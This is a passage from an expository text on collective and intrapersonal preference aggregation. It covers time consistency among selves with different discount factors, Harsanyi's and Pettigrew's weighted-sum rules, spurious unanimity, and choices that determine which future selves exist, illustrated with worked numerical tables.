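Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that what Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is really stationarity and time invariance combined. Stationarity concerns rankings made at a single date, while time consistency and time invariance link rankings made at different dates.

Yoram Halevy observed in 2015 that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a person's preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and the person prefers one of two plans that have the same outcome in the first period. By stationarity, they would also prefer the rest of that plan if it started now. By time invariance, they will still prefer it when the next period arrives, as time consistency requires.

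Pakhnin gives three sequences of selves that each satisfy only one of the requirements. The table lists the weights each self puts on its own period and on later ones.

| | Self at date 0 | Self at date 1 | Self at date 2 | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias only at the start | 1, βδ, βδ², … | 1, δ, δ², … | 1, δ, δ², … | time consistency |
| The same present bias at every date | 1, βδ, βδ², … | 1, βδ, βδ², … | 1, βδ, βδ², … | time invariance |
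| Patience that changes with age | 1, δ₀, δ₀², … | 1, δ₁, δ₁², … | 1, δ₂, δ₂², … | stationarity |

Someone whose patience changes with age can therefore have an exponential discounter as every self and still keep overturning earlier plans.

Jackson and Yariv's proof shows that a group of people with different discount factors can't have stationary preferences unless one of them dictates. It leads to reversals only because they also assume time invariance. Millner and Heal drop that assumption. They prove that a weighted sum is time-consistent exactly when each person's weight at date τ is proportional to their original weight times $\delta^\tau$, where δ is that person's own discount factor. If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, this gives:

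| Date | Constantine's weight | Patience's weight | Value of 15 one period later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 9.75 |
| 1 | 38.5% | 61.5% | 10.27 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 91.3% | 11.61 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 11.96 |

At date 0, the household prefers 10 now to 15 later. At date 1, it prefers the 15, as it had planned. The household never reverses a plan, and nobody's weight falls to zero, although Constantine's soon becomes very small.

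The changing weights look less unfair if we count what Constantine has already consumed. Millner and Heal show that these weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's whole stream of consumption, including the past, discounted from date 0. By date 10, the early periods that Constantine mostly cares about are over.

Millner and Heal argue for time-consistent planning with an example of twins who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient, Bertha is patient, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more than Bertha. A planner with time-invariant preferences would treat this as a new problem and take some of Bertha's savings to make the shares equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair. A time-consistent planner would let Bertha keep her savings.

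Millner and Heal also cite a 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues. The records did not fit a model in which household members share one discount factor and have constant weights, but many households fit a model in which members have different discount factors and their weights change in the way Millner and Heal describe. Adams and colleagues took this as evidence that households are time-inconsistent, but under Millner and Heal's definitions it suggests that many are consistent.

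The distinction still causes confusion. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) models how companies should pay shareholders with different discount rates. It cites Millner and Heal, along with Jackson and Yariv, for the claim that non-dictatorial groups are generally time-inconsistent, but Millner and Heal wrote their article to dispute that claim.

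### Selves that begin at different dates

Constantine and Patience are both present throughout and care about every period from the start. A 60-year-old self, by contrast, may not care how much the person consumed at 30. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (2021) notes that many philosophers call this discounting of the past "future bias".

Jackson and Yariv's result, like their theorem about votes, applies directly to selves who all discount from the same early date. Selves might do this if they thought good things matter more when they come early in life, but disagreed about how much more.

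Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, offer a model closer to ordinary impatience, although they designed it for generations. Each person lives for one period, ignores consumption before it and discounts consumption after it. Earlier theorems required the group to follow the people alive at a given date whenever they all agree. Within one life, only one self is present at each date, so that requirement lets the present self's preferences decide. Feng and Ke require the group to follow a preference only when everyone alive now or later shares it.

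This weaker condition allows a consistent compromise. In one example, a life has three periods, and the first self has a discount factor of 0.5 while the second has one of 0.8. All the selves value consumption within a period in the same way. The three selves have weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.24.

| | Weight on period 1 | Weight on period 2 | Weight on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
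| Second self | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Third self | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The totals match those of someone with a constant discount factor of 0.9. A person who uses 0.9 at every date therefore never reverses a plan, follows the selves whenever they all agree, and gives each of them some weight. When the second period arrives, we can leave out the first self and get the same discount factor by weighting the other two selves 1 and 0.1.

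This works for any overall discount factor higher than every self's own. The earlier selves' combined weight on a period is at most their highest discount factor times the total weight on the period before. If the person's overall factor is higher than the selves' highest, some weight is always left for the new self. So a change in patience alone doesn't force a person to choose between reversals and a dictator.

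The compromise favours saving. The first self would rather have 10 units now than 15 next period, which it values at 7.5, but under the compromise's discount factor of 0.9 the 15 units are worth 13.5. Later selves lose nothing when an earlier one goes without, so counting them always makes the person more patient. In *The social discount rate* (2004), Andrew Caplin and John Leahy argue on similar grounds that governments should be more patient than private citizens. People may later regret spending so much, and the plan they choose in the present is the most short-sighted of the efficient ones.

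Changes in taste are harder to accommodate. Feng and Ke mostly assume that children inherit their parents' tastes and discounting, so each set of tastes is present in every generation. If members of the same generation have different enough tastes and the horizon is long, the planner must be more patient in the long run than the most patient of them, but can still use a constant discount factor.

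A person has only one self at a time. If only the first self cares about the first period, a weighted sum must value that period by the first self's tastes. A rule that values every period in the same way would then have to use those tastes for the person's whole life, so it could not give any weight to a later self with different tastes.

The person can still be time-consistent by using the same weighted sum of all the selves' values throughout life, with the valuation of each period reflecting the tastes of the selves who care about it. But then past selves must keep their weight in decisions about the future. Leaving out the first self made no difference in the table because all three selves had the same tastes. If the first self had wanted to spend the second period playing in a band and the second self had not, leaving out the first self could have overturned the plan. To be consistent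 in this way, Blandine would have to keep giving some weight to a wish she no longer has.

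## Unanimity and averages when strength of preference counts

Adding up the values that several selves place on a plan makes sense only if the numbers mean the same thing for each self. Economists usually get such numbers from choices between gambles, a method due to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It starts by giving a self's worst and best options any two numbers, say 0 and 10. If the twenty-year-old in the running example is indifferent between the coast and a gamble with an 80% chance of the city and a 20% chance of the farm, the coast is worth 8 to them. Suppose the method gives these values for the three selves:

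| | At 20 | At 40 | At 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Coast | 8 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Farm | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Majority voting still produces a cycle, but the totals put the coast first, the city second and the farm third.

However, the choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary. A scale from 0 to 30 for the sixty-year-old describes the same choices between gambles equally well. The totals then become 28 for the city, 18 for the coast and 33 for the farm, so the farm wins.

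Knowing how each self chooses between gambles is therefore not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) cites several proofs that the impossibility remains. Arrow's independence condition requires a rule to rank the city and the coast using only the selves' preferences about those two places. Gambles between the two reveal only which one a self prefers, because every self who prefers the city also prefers a gamble with a higher chance of the city.

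With a common scale, a rule can compare one self's gain with another's loss. Pettigrew shows that weighted averages then meet versions of all Arrow's conditions. If every self gives x a higher value than y, so does the average. No self is a dictator if several have some weight. The averages also satisfy a version of the independence condition, provided the person fixes the weights in advance.

### Measuring selves on one scale

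Many economists doubt that anyone can compare strengths of preference between people. According to Pettigrew, the philosopher R. A. Briggs was the first to raise this problem for selves, arguing in 2015 that strengths of preference may be no easier to compare between one person's selves.

Pettigrew begins his answer by claiming that strength of desire is a real quantity. The more someone wants a thing, the more they hope for it, the more disappointed they are to miss it, and the greater the risks they will take to get it. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a person who risks their life to get a university education, and so evidently values it very highly. On this view, choices between gambles measure desire the way a thermometer measures temperature, and can sometimes give a wrong reading.

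The two selves' readings still have to be put on the same scale. Harsanyi proposed imagining being each person in turn and asking, for example, whether it would be better to be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this for the selves that matter most, such as the parent they might become. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, also doubt that preferences of this kind can provide the comparisons.

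Another proposal gives every self's worst outcome the value 0 and its best outcome the value 1. Pettigrew objects that someone who imagines worse and worse nightmares would then value a lemon ice cream more and more, because the ice cream moves up the scale as the worst outcome gets worse.

A third idea, adapted from Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty, is to find two outcomes whose value to a person stays the same over time, and to line up the scales of their successive selves at those two points. Aneri expects police work to make her more conformist, so she will come to value every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she does now, whichever ice cream she eats. Only the difference in value between a day with chocolate and the same day with vanilla stays the same. That difference fixes the size of a unit but not the zero point. With a fixed group of selves, the zero doesn't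 matter, because moving it changes every option's total equally, but it does matter when a choice affects which selves will exist.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in how much a person values an option over time with differences in how much they value two options at one time. Suppose the forty-year-old in the table judges that the value they place on the coast has risen by the amount by which they used to prefer the city to the coast. That difference was 2, so the coast is now worth 8 + 2 = 10. They also judge that the value they place on the city has fallen by the amount by which they used to prefer the city to the farm. That difference was 10, so the city is now worth 10 − 10 = 0. These two judgements fix the unit and the zero of the forty-year-old's scale, and their choices between gambles then determine the farm's value of 3.

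Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect such judgements, because people don't have to know the absolute strength of any desire. But they do have to say how much their liking for the coast has grown, which already compares two selves, so someone who shares Briggs's doubt could reply that the method assumes what it should establish. The method is more useful to someone who accepts that the comparisons make sense and wants to know how to make them. A forty-year-old may also find the comparisons much easier than a twenty-year-old, who can only guess how their feelings about the coast will change.

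Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, is more pessimistic about comparing selves in different possible futures. His example is Simone, who would be glad of her decision whether she had a child or not. He argues that it doesn't help to compare how satisfied the two future Simones would be, because how well a life satisfies someone's preferences depends on the range of options they measure it against, and the two Simones would have different ranges. He concludes that large decisions like hers often have no best option. He leaves aside comparisons between a person's actual earlier and later selves, so his argument doesn't directly affect the city, coast and farm example.

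### Harsanyi's theorem for selves

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values. Applied to a life, the theorem assumes that each self ranks gambles by their expected value, that the whole person does too, and that whenever all the selves are indifferent between two gambles, so is the person. It then follows that

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x) + c,$$

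where $U_i(x)$ is the value of option x to self i, the weights $w_i$ are the same for every option, and c is a constant. If we also require the person to prefer x whenever some self prefers it and no self prefers the alternative, we can choose weights that are all positive.

To see why the sum has this form, suppose that a village is worth 5 to the twenty-year-old, 1.5 to the forty-year-old and 8 to the sixty-year-old, in each case exactly halfway between the city and the farm. All three are then indifferent between the village and a coin toss between the other two, so the whole person must be as well. The village is therefore halfway between the city and the farm for the person too. The same reasoning works for gambles with any other probabilities, so if the selves' values for one option are a mixture of their values for others, the person's value for it must be the same mixture of the person's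 own values. Only a weighted sum meets this condition in general.

As Peitler and Schlag note, Harsanyi did not say what the weights should be. His theorem also does not require a common scale. If we triple the sixty-year-old's numbers and divide that self's weight by three, the ranking stays the same. But a person who wants to give their selves equal weight needs a common scale to know what equal weight means.

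### The Aggregate Utility Solution

Harsanyi's gambles have known probabilities, but in real life a person's selves may disagree about what is likely. Pettigrew's rule, which he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution, uses the present self's beliefs and averages only the selves' values. The value of an act a is

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \,\|\, a) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a, w_s).$$

Each state s describes both how the world turns out, $w_s$, and what each self would value if it turned out that way. $P(s\,\|\,a)$ is how likely the person now thinks s is, supposing they choose a. $U_{s,i}(a,w_s)$ is how much self i, as it would be in state s, values doing a in $w_s$. The weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1 within each state.

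Suppose Fernando can either commit part of his pension to charity or leave it to his children. His present self values the charity option at 8 and the inheritance at 5. He thinks there is an 80% chance that his retired self will value charity at 3 and the inheritance at 9, and a 20% chance that his values will stay the same. If we ignore his past selves and weight his present and retired selves equally, charity averages 5.5 and the inheritance 7 if his values shift, and the averages are 8 and 5 if they don't.

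| Weight on present self | Charity | Children |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.0 | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 |
| 60% | 0.8 × 6.0 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 | 0.8 × 6.6 + 0.2 × 5 ≈ 6.3 |

He should opt in to the charity scheme if his present self has more than about 58% of the weight.

Pettigrew treats beliefs and values differently because beliefs have a shared goal, which is accuracy. If someone deciding for a group takes the others' beliefs into account and then uses their own best estimate of the facts, nobody in the group can complain. But the others could complain if that person considered only their own values.

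Pettigrew defends averaging with an argument about distance. Suppose three people value a trip to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and a game of darts at 6, 9 and 3. We could propose 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts as the group's values, but 6 and 4 would be closer to each person's values. Using ordinary straight-line distance, which he derives from five conditions, Pettigrew shows that whenever a proposal isn't a weighted average, some other proposal is closer to everyone. No such improvement is possible on any weighted average, including one that gives a single self all the weight. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the argument therefore doesn't determine what the weights should be.

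Susanne Burri objects in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that this leaves Fernando without practical guidance, because the rule allows him either choice. She sees the rule as a way to check decisions reached by other means. Someone can ask whether any set of weights would support their decision, and think again if none would. Pettigrew discusses which weights are more reasonable, but he doesn't think rationality requires any particular ones. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

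In a 2021 review of Pettigrew's book, David Strohmaier points out that people can have preferences about what to value, as Giang does when he wishes he were less serious. Pettigrew spends only three pages on a solution based on such higher-order preferences before rejecting it. Strohmaier suggests that these preferences deserve more space, especially since they come up again later in the book.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

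Pettigrew's rule sometimes recommends one option when every self prefers the other, even though it seems obvious that the person should choose the one they all prefer. His example is about two people, Isaak and Jeremy, choosing a restaurant. Tonight's menus depend on which of two states holds. Isaak thinks the first state has a 10% chance, while Jeremy thinks it has a 90% chance.

| | Silvio's, state 1 | Silvio's, state 2 | Thai Garden, state 1 | Thai Garden, state 2 |
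|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Isaak | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Value to Jeremy | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Isaak values Silvio's at 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1 and Thai Garden at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Jeremy values Silvio's at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 and Thai Garden at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Both prefer Silvio's, so any weighted average of these overall values favours it too. But if we average their beliefs and their values separately, each state has a probability of 50%. Silvio's is then worth 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.5 and Thai Garden 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.

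Isaak and Jeremy agree only because they disagree about both the probabilities and the values. Each would prefer Thai Garden in the state he considers unlikely, but they disagree about which state that is. On the averaged values, Thai Garden is better in the first state and equally good in the second, so it has the higher expected value unless the first state has probability zero. If Isaak and Jeremy were two selves of one person, with Isaak as the present self, Pettigrew's rule would use Isaak's beliefs and favour Thai Garden by 2.0 to 1.7.

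The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, as *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts. Pettigrew argues that when people agree on a choice but disagree on the reasons for it, we should combine their reasons rather than their choices. He gives the example of ten miners trapped in one of two flooding shafts. If rescuers block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live. If they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, nine live. One rescuer is certain the miners are in shaft A, and the other is certain they are in shaft B, so each prefers blocking a shaft to blocking neither. But if we give their beliefs equal weight, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, so blocking neither is best.

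This argument assumes that beliefs and values really cause a person's preferences. Some theorists regard them only as a convenient way to describe those preferences, so on their view there are no deeper reasons to combine. Pettigrew thinks such cases count against their view.

Mongin also proved an impossibility theorem for people who differ in both beliefs and values. In many of these cases, no ranking based on a single set of beliefs and a single set of values can respect all their shared preferences. The restaurant example suggests why. When we average Isaak's and Jeremy's overall values equally, Jeremy's tastes count nine times as much as Isaak's in the first state, because Jeremy thinks that state is nine times as likely as Isaak does. In the second state, the reverse is true. The same meal could therefore be worth different amounts in different states, which standard expected utility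 theory does not allow.

A committee may be able to accept that, since nobody expects it to think like a single person. An individual seeking advice will find it harder to accept, because they will want to act on one coherent view of the world. According to Peitler and Schlag, economists have tried to escape the theorem either by relaxing the rationality requirements on the combined ranking or by relaxing the Pareto condition. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues relaxed the Pareto condition in 2004, requiring the combined ranking to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities.

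Even agreement on probabilities can be misleading. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) illustrates this problem, called *complementary ignorance*, with a race between three horses. Suppose one person knows that horse 2 can't win and gives horse 1 a 60% chance, while another knows that horse 1 can't win and gives horse 2 a 60% chance. Both give horse 3 a 40% chance, so both would rather bet that horse 1 or horse 2 will win than that horse 3 will. But together they know enough to conclude that horse 3 is certain to win, and they could avoid the mistake by sharing what they know. A person's earlier selves can pass information to later ones but can't receive any from them, and a later self may have forgotten something that an earlier one knew.

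For choices that don't affect how likely each state is, one form of unanimity does bind under Pettigrew's rule. If every self with any weight values one option more than another in every possible state, its average value is also higher in every state, and the person should choose it however likely they think each state is. For these choices, Pettigrew overrides a preference the selves all share only when at least one of them values the other option more in some state.

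### When more detail reverses the answer

Combining beliefs and values separately causes another problem, which Hild identified in *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*. In Pettigrew's version, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which they both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. The film might be a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city.

| | Chance of biography | Value of biography | Value of drama | Expected value of going |
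|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maura | 75% | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| Noni | 25% | −5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 50% | −1 | −1 | |

If they treat "seeing *Washington*" as a single outcome, both value it at 1, so the average is 1 and they should go. If they distinguish the two kinds of film, each kind has an average value of −1, so they should stay at home. Neither has changed their mind, so the answer depends only on how much detail they include when describing the outcomes.

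In *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) show that the answer may keep reversing as people add more detail. Hild proves that every rule of this kind that respects unanimity about outcomes has the same instability.

Pettigrew accepts that his own rule has this problem, even though it uses only present beliefs. Suppose Noni is the person last week and Maura is the same person today, after hearing something that made the biography more likely. Both selves value the trip as a whole at 1, but the average value of either film is −1. The instability arises because last week's overall value for the trip depended on beliefs the person has since given up.

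His solution is to describe the outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change how any self values any of them. In the example, this means distinguishing the two kinds of film, so the person should stay at home. For a choice that affects a whole life, the description has to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. The rule then gives a definite answer in principle, but a twenty-year-old can hardly list everything that might matter to them at sixty. If they leave something out, the rule might give the opposite answer, and they would have no way to tell.

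### Unanimity among present-biased selves

Behavioural economists use unanimity to judge the choices of people who discount quasi-hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the present. Under the *multi-self Pareto criterion*, one plan is better than another if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other. This avoids comparing strengths of preference.

The unanimity criterion often gives no answer. For example, the person described earlier, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, plans to wait for 15 units instead of taking 10 units a period earlier, then takes the 10 when it becomes available. The self who makes the plan and the self who would receive the 15 both prefer waiting, but the self in between prefers the 10. The criterion therefore doesn't rank the two options, although economists wanted a criterion for this kind of case.

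If selves don't care about past consumption, the last self cares only about the final period. A plan that leaves even slightly less for that period than another can't count as better, however much all the earlier selves would gain.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed judging plans by their *long-run utility* instead. This measure discounts only by δ and leaves out the extra factor β, which they treat as a temptation. By this measure, one period before the 10 becomes available, the 10 is worth 9 and the 15 about 12.2, so the person should wait. Long-run utility ranks every pair of plans, but only by excluding one of the person's attitudes.

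Krügel and Uhl (2021), in *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict*, argue that economists make such decisions inconsistently. Economists side with the self who planned ahead when they explain a reversal by present bias, but with the self who will consume the goods when they explain it by a change in circumstances, such as hunger. Suppose someone who has just eaten orders an apple for next week, but wants a chocolate bar when the time comes. If the reversal is put down to present bias, they really want the apple, but if it is put down to hunger, they really want the chocolate. An outside adviser can rarely tell which explanation is right, so Krügel and Uhl warn that economists could justify almost any intervention. They add that the person may have correctly foreseen the later craving and disagreed with it.

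Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid taking sides. In their approach, published in 2009, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is also available. Economists may set aside choices that rest on a mistake, such as misreading a label. But the person in the example chooses the 15 in advance and the 10 on the day, and need not be mistaken either time. Unless there is a reason to discard one of those choices, this approach doesn't rank the two options either.

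### Letting the available options set the scale

Peitler and Schlag want a rule that ranks every pair of plans without ignoring any self. They keep three requirements: the combined preferences must follow the standard theory of choice between gambles, respect the Pareto principle, and stay the same if two selves exchange preferences. They relax Arrow's restrictions on what else a rule may consider.

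Peitler and Schlag point out that, besides independence, Arrow assumed that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on which others are available. They doubt this, citing the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who might leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. They therefore let the available options affect the ranking, but removing a *comparable* option must not change how the others rank. An option is comparable if each self is indifferent between it and some gamble on the others.

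They prove that, if there are enough possible options, only one rule meets these conditions along with independence. It gives each self's worst available option the value 0 and its best available option the value 1, then adds up the selves' values. If they relax independence instead, the same method applies to all the options that could arise in that setting, not just those available now. Both rules fix the weights that Harsanyi left open, since every self gets the same range.

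With only two options, the first rule is the same as majority voting, because each self gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other. In the choice between 10 and 15, two of the three selves favour waiting, so the person should wait.

For a richer example, suppose someone with the same β and δ has a fixed sum to spend over three periods and gets satisfaction equal to the square root of what they spend in each. If each self is indifferent to past spending, the three approaches divide the money like this:

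| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self decides | 58.2% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Long-run utility | 40.5% | 32.8% | 26.6% |
| Peitler and Schlag's first rule | 9.4% | 28.4% | 62.3% |

Peitler and Schlag's rule gives the most to the third period because all three selves care about it, while only the first self cares about the first period. Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that this result depends on assuming people are indifferent to their past consumption, and they leave open whether that is true.

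The same assumption creates a problem for long-run utility. Suppose there is no present bias, so β = 1, satisfaction equals spending, and δ is still 0.9. The first self is indifferent between spending 9 in period 1 and spending 10 in period 2. The second self prefers the second plan, and the third is indifferent. The Pareto principle therefore ranks the second plan higher, but long-run utility ranks the two plans equally because without present bias it always agrees with the first self.

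Peitler and Schlag's method of setting the scale is a version of the one that Pettigrew rejected because of the person who imagines nightmares. The city, coast and farm example shows why it might matter. On the values in the first table, each self's range is already 0 to 10, so the coast wins. Now suppose a village also becomes available. It is worth 5 to the selves at 40 and 60, but the twenty-year-old dreads it and values it at −30. That self's range now runs from −30 to 10. Converting everything to a scale from 0 to 1 gives these values:

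| | At 20 | At 40 | At 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Coast | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Farm | 0.75 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.05 |
| Village | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The farm now wins. The twenty-year-old dislikes it as much as before, but the difference between the city and the farm is now only a quarter of that self's range. Peitler and Schlag can reply that the available options are relevant context, as with the apples. This reply is easier to accept for good manners than for a choice of home, because a village where the person was never going to live has reduced the twenty-year-old's influence over where they do live.

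## Worked cases: choices that determine which future selves exist

All the rules so far begin with a fixed list of selves. There is no such list in advance when someone decides whether to have a child or emigrate, because the decision determines which later selves get a vote on it, as it did when Aneri chose between the police and conservation. The selves then form an *endogenous electorate*.

The theorems still hold for each possible life taken separately. Arrow's conditions conflict both for the selves who would exist if the person emigrated and for those who would exist if the person stayed. But even a perfect rule for each group of selves would leave the person with two rankings and no way to choose between them.

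The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought ordinary decision theory does not cover such choices. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared it to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Picking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is too small a decision for the theory, and choices that change what a person values are too big.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All the person's friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they call it the best thing ever. Their advice is hard to weigh, because becoming a vampire may be what makes people like being one.

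The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two effects of a transformative experience. People learn what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and their core preferences and goals may change. A change in preferences alters the electorate, and because people don't know beforehand what the experience is like, it is hard to predict who the new voters will be.

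### When both lives win

Suppose someone is deciding whether to move abroad. If they move, they will come to love the new country, and if they stay, they will grow more attached to home. We count the present self and three later ones, and assume we can measure all their values on one scale.

| | Value of moving | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 4 | 6 |
| Each of three later selves, after moving | 8 | 3 |
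| Each of three later selves, after staying | 2 | 7 |

If the person moves, moving wins by three votes to one, and if they stay, staying wins by four votes to none. A majority therefore approves of whichever they do, so the vote gives them no reason to choose either.

Pettigrew's averaging rule can compare the two lives, because it values each option by the selves who would exist if the person chose it:

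$$\text{moving: } \frac{4 + 3\times 8}{4} = 7, \qquad \text{staying: } \frac{6 + 3\times 7}{4} = 6.75.$$

Moving wins narrowly. If the present self has a share p of the weight, moving is worth 8 − 4p and staying is worth 7 − p, so moving wins only if p is below a third. With four equally weighted selves, p is a quarter. With three, p would be a third and the options would tie, so here too the answer depends on how we divide the life.

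The choice may also change how many selves exist. Suppose the new country has better hospitals, so that moving adds a fifth self, who values the move at 5. The average for moving falls to 6.6, and staying wins. It seems odd that extra, fairly happy years could count against moving. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, acknowledges that averaging may be implausible in such cases, for the same reason as average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise people's average wellbeing.

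Adding up the values instead gives 33 for moving and 27 for staying. But if we move the zero of the scale by subtracting 7 from every value, the totals become −2 and −1, and staying wins again. To use totals, the person has to decide how highly a self must value its life before adding that self counts as an improvement.

### When both lives lose

Pettigrew also describes Cheragh, who has been planning a great novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the novel achieves, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had. Krister Bykvist describes a similar case in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). Someone who married would become a perfectionist about marriage and then prefer to be single, but if they stayed single, they would prefer to be married.

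The decision about whether to move has the same structure if we change the later selves' values. Suppose those who moved value moving at 3 and staying at 8, and those who stayed value staying at 2 and moving at 7. If the person moves, all four selves would rather have stayed. If the person stays, three of the four would rather have moved. The averages still favour moving, by 3.25 to 3.

Some philosophers suggest choosing only *ratifiable* options, those that a person would still consider best after taking them. This rule allows either of two lives if the person would prefer whichever one they chose, and neither if they would always prefer the one they didn't choose. Bykvist objects that there can be a right choice even when no option is ratifiable.

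Bykvist himself proposes that each possible self should have a say only about the life it leads. We compare how much the person would value moving if they moved with how much they would value staying if they stayed. Among the later selves, moving wins by 8 to 7 in the first version and by 3 to 2 in the second. Bykvist argues that this does not ignore the regret of someone who wishes they had stayed, because the person's attitude to their whole life already takes that regret into account. He deliberately leaves out conflicts between earlier and later selves, so his proposal does not settle how much the present self's reluctance should count.

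Bykvist also shows that even unanimity can mislead when some of the selves are only possible. It seems safe to say that one life is better than another if the person would prefer it whichever of the two they led. But suppose that where someone lives affects their ranking of the city, coast and farm like this:

| | If they live in the city | If they live on the coast | If they live on the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
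| First choice | farm | city | coast |
| Second choice | city | coast | farm |
| Third choice | coast | farm | city |

The city self and the coast self both prefer the city to the coast. The coast self and the farm self both prefer the coast to the farm, and the farm self and the city self both prefer the farm to the city. These are the same three rankings that produced a majority cycle among successive selves, where one self was outvoted in each comparison. The cycle remains here even though the two selves whose lives we are comparing agree every time.

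### Deciding who gets a vote

The table shows what several rules recommend in the two versions of the decision to move.

| Rule | Later selves are content | Later selves have regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Majority within each life | both options win | both options lose |
| Average within each life | moving, 7 to 6.75 | moving, 3.25 to 3 |
| Count only selves who exist either way | staying, 6 to 4 | staying, 6 to 4 |
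| Let all seven possible selves vote | staying, 4 to 3 | staying, 4 to 3 |
| Require approval before and after | staying | neither |

In this example, only the present self exists whatever the person chooses, so counting only such selves ignores all the later selves who would live with the result. A later self could keep its vote if its values would be the same in both lives, but it would lose its vote entirely if moving changed them even slightly.

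Letting every possible self vote gives influence to selves who may never exist. In one of Bykvist's examples, a person would value one life at 0 and another at 20, whichever of the two they led. Then a third life becomes available, and in that life they would value the first at 50 and the second at 5. If we add up all three selves' values, the first life wins by 50 to 45, even though the person would be indifferent to it if they led it and would love the second if they led that.

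Another possibility is to weight each self by its chance of existing. That chance depends on the decision, so the person would have to predict their own choice first. In the version with contented selves, someone who thinks they are 50% likely to move gets weighted totals of 19 for moving and 21 for staying. At 80%, the totals are 24.4 and 17.4. Under this rule, people who already expect to move should move. In the version with regrets, people should stay if they are confident that they will move, and move if they are confident that they will stay.

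Pettigrew avoids this circularity by asking how likely each self would be if the person chose a given option. Suppose moving has a 70% chance of producing the contented selves and a 30% chance of producing those with regrets. Moving is then worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3.25 ≈ 5.9, compared with 6.75 for staying. Moving is the better option only if the chance of contentment is above about 93%, and few people considering emigration could be that sure.

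Requiring approval both before and after a choice gives the present and later selves a veto. The rule blocks the move in both versions because the present self opposes moving. In the version with regrets, the rule also blocks staying, but the person will stay anyway if they do nothing.

### Living past a hundred

In *Humans are not agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a person who does not want to live beyond 100 but who, every year, wants to survive until the next. The two wishes conflict only when the person reaches 100. Suppose the yearly wish prevails from then on, and we count one self for each year from age 20.

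The eighty selves aged 20 to 99 want life to end at 100. If the person lives to 110, only eleven selves want to continue, so the younger selves win easily. If the person lives to 180, those who want to continue win by 81 to 80. Each extra year adds a self who wants to continue, so a long enough life always has majority support.

Averages have the same problem if the older selves value their long lives more than the younger ones value dying at 100, because enough extra years will give the long life the higher average. If we count only the selves who exist either way, the eighty younger selves decide, and a 100-year-old who wants to live another year gets no say.

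### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often justify an unappealing choice by saying they will be glad of it later. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Elizabeth Harman examines when this is a good argument. The argument seems reasonable for someone on a sofa deciding whether to go for a run. Pettigrew's character Deborah, adapted from one of Harman's examples, shows how it can fail.

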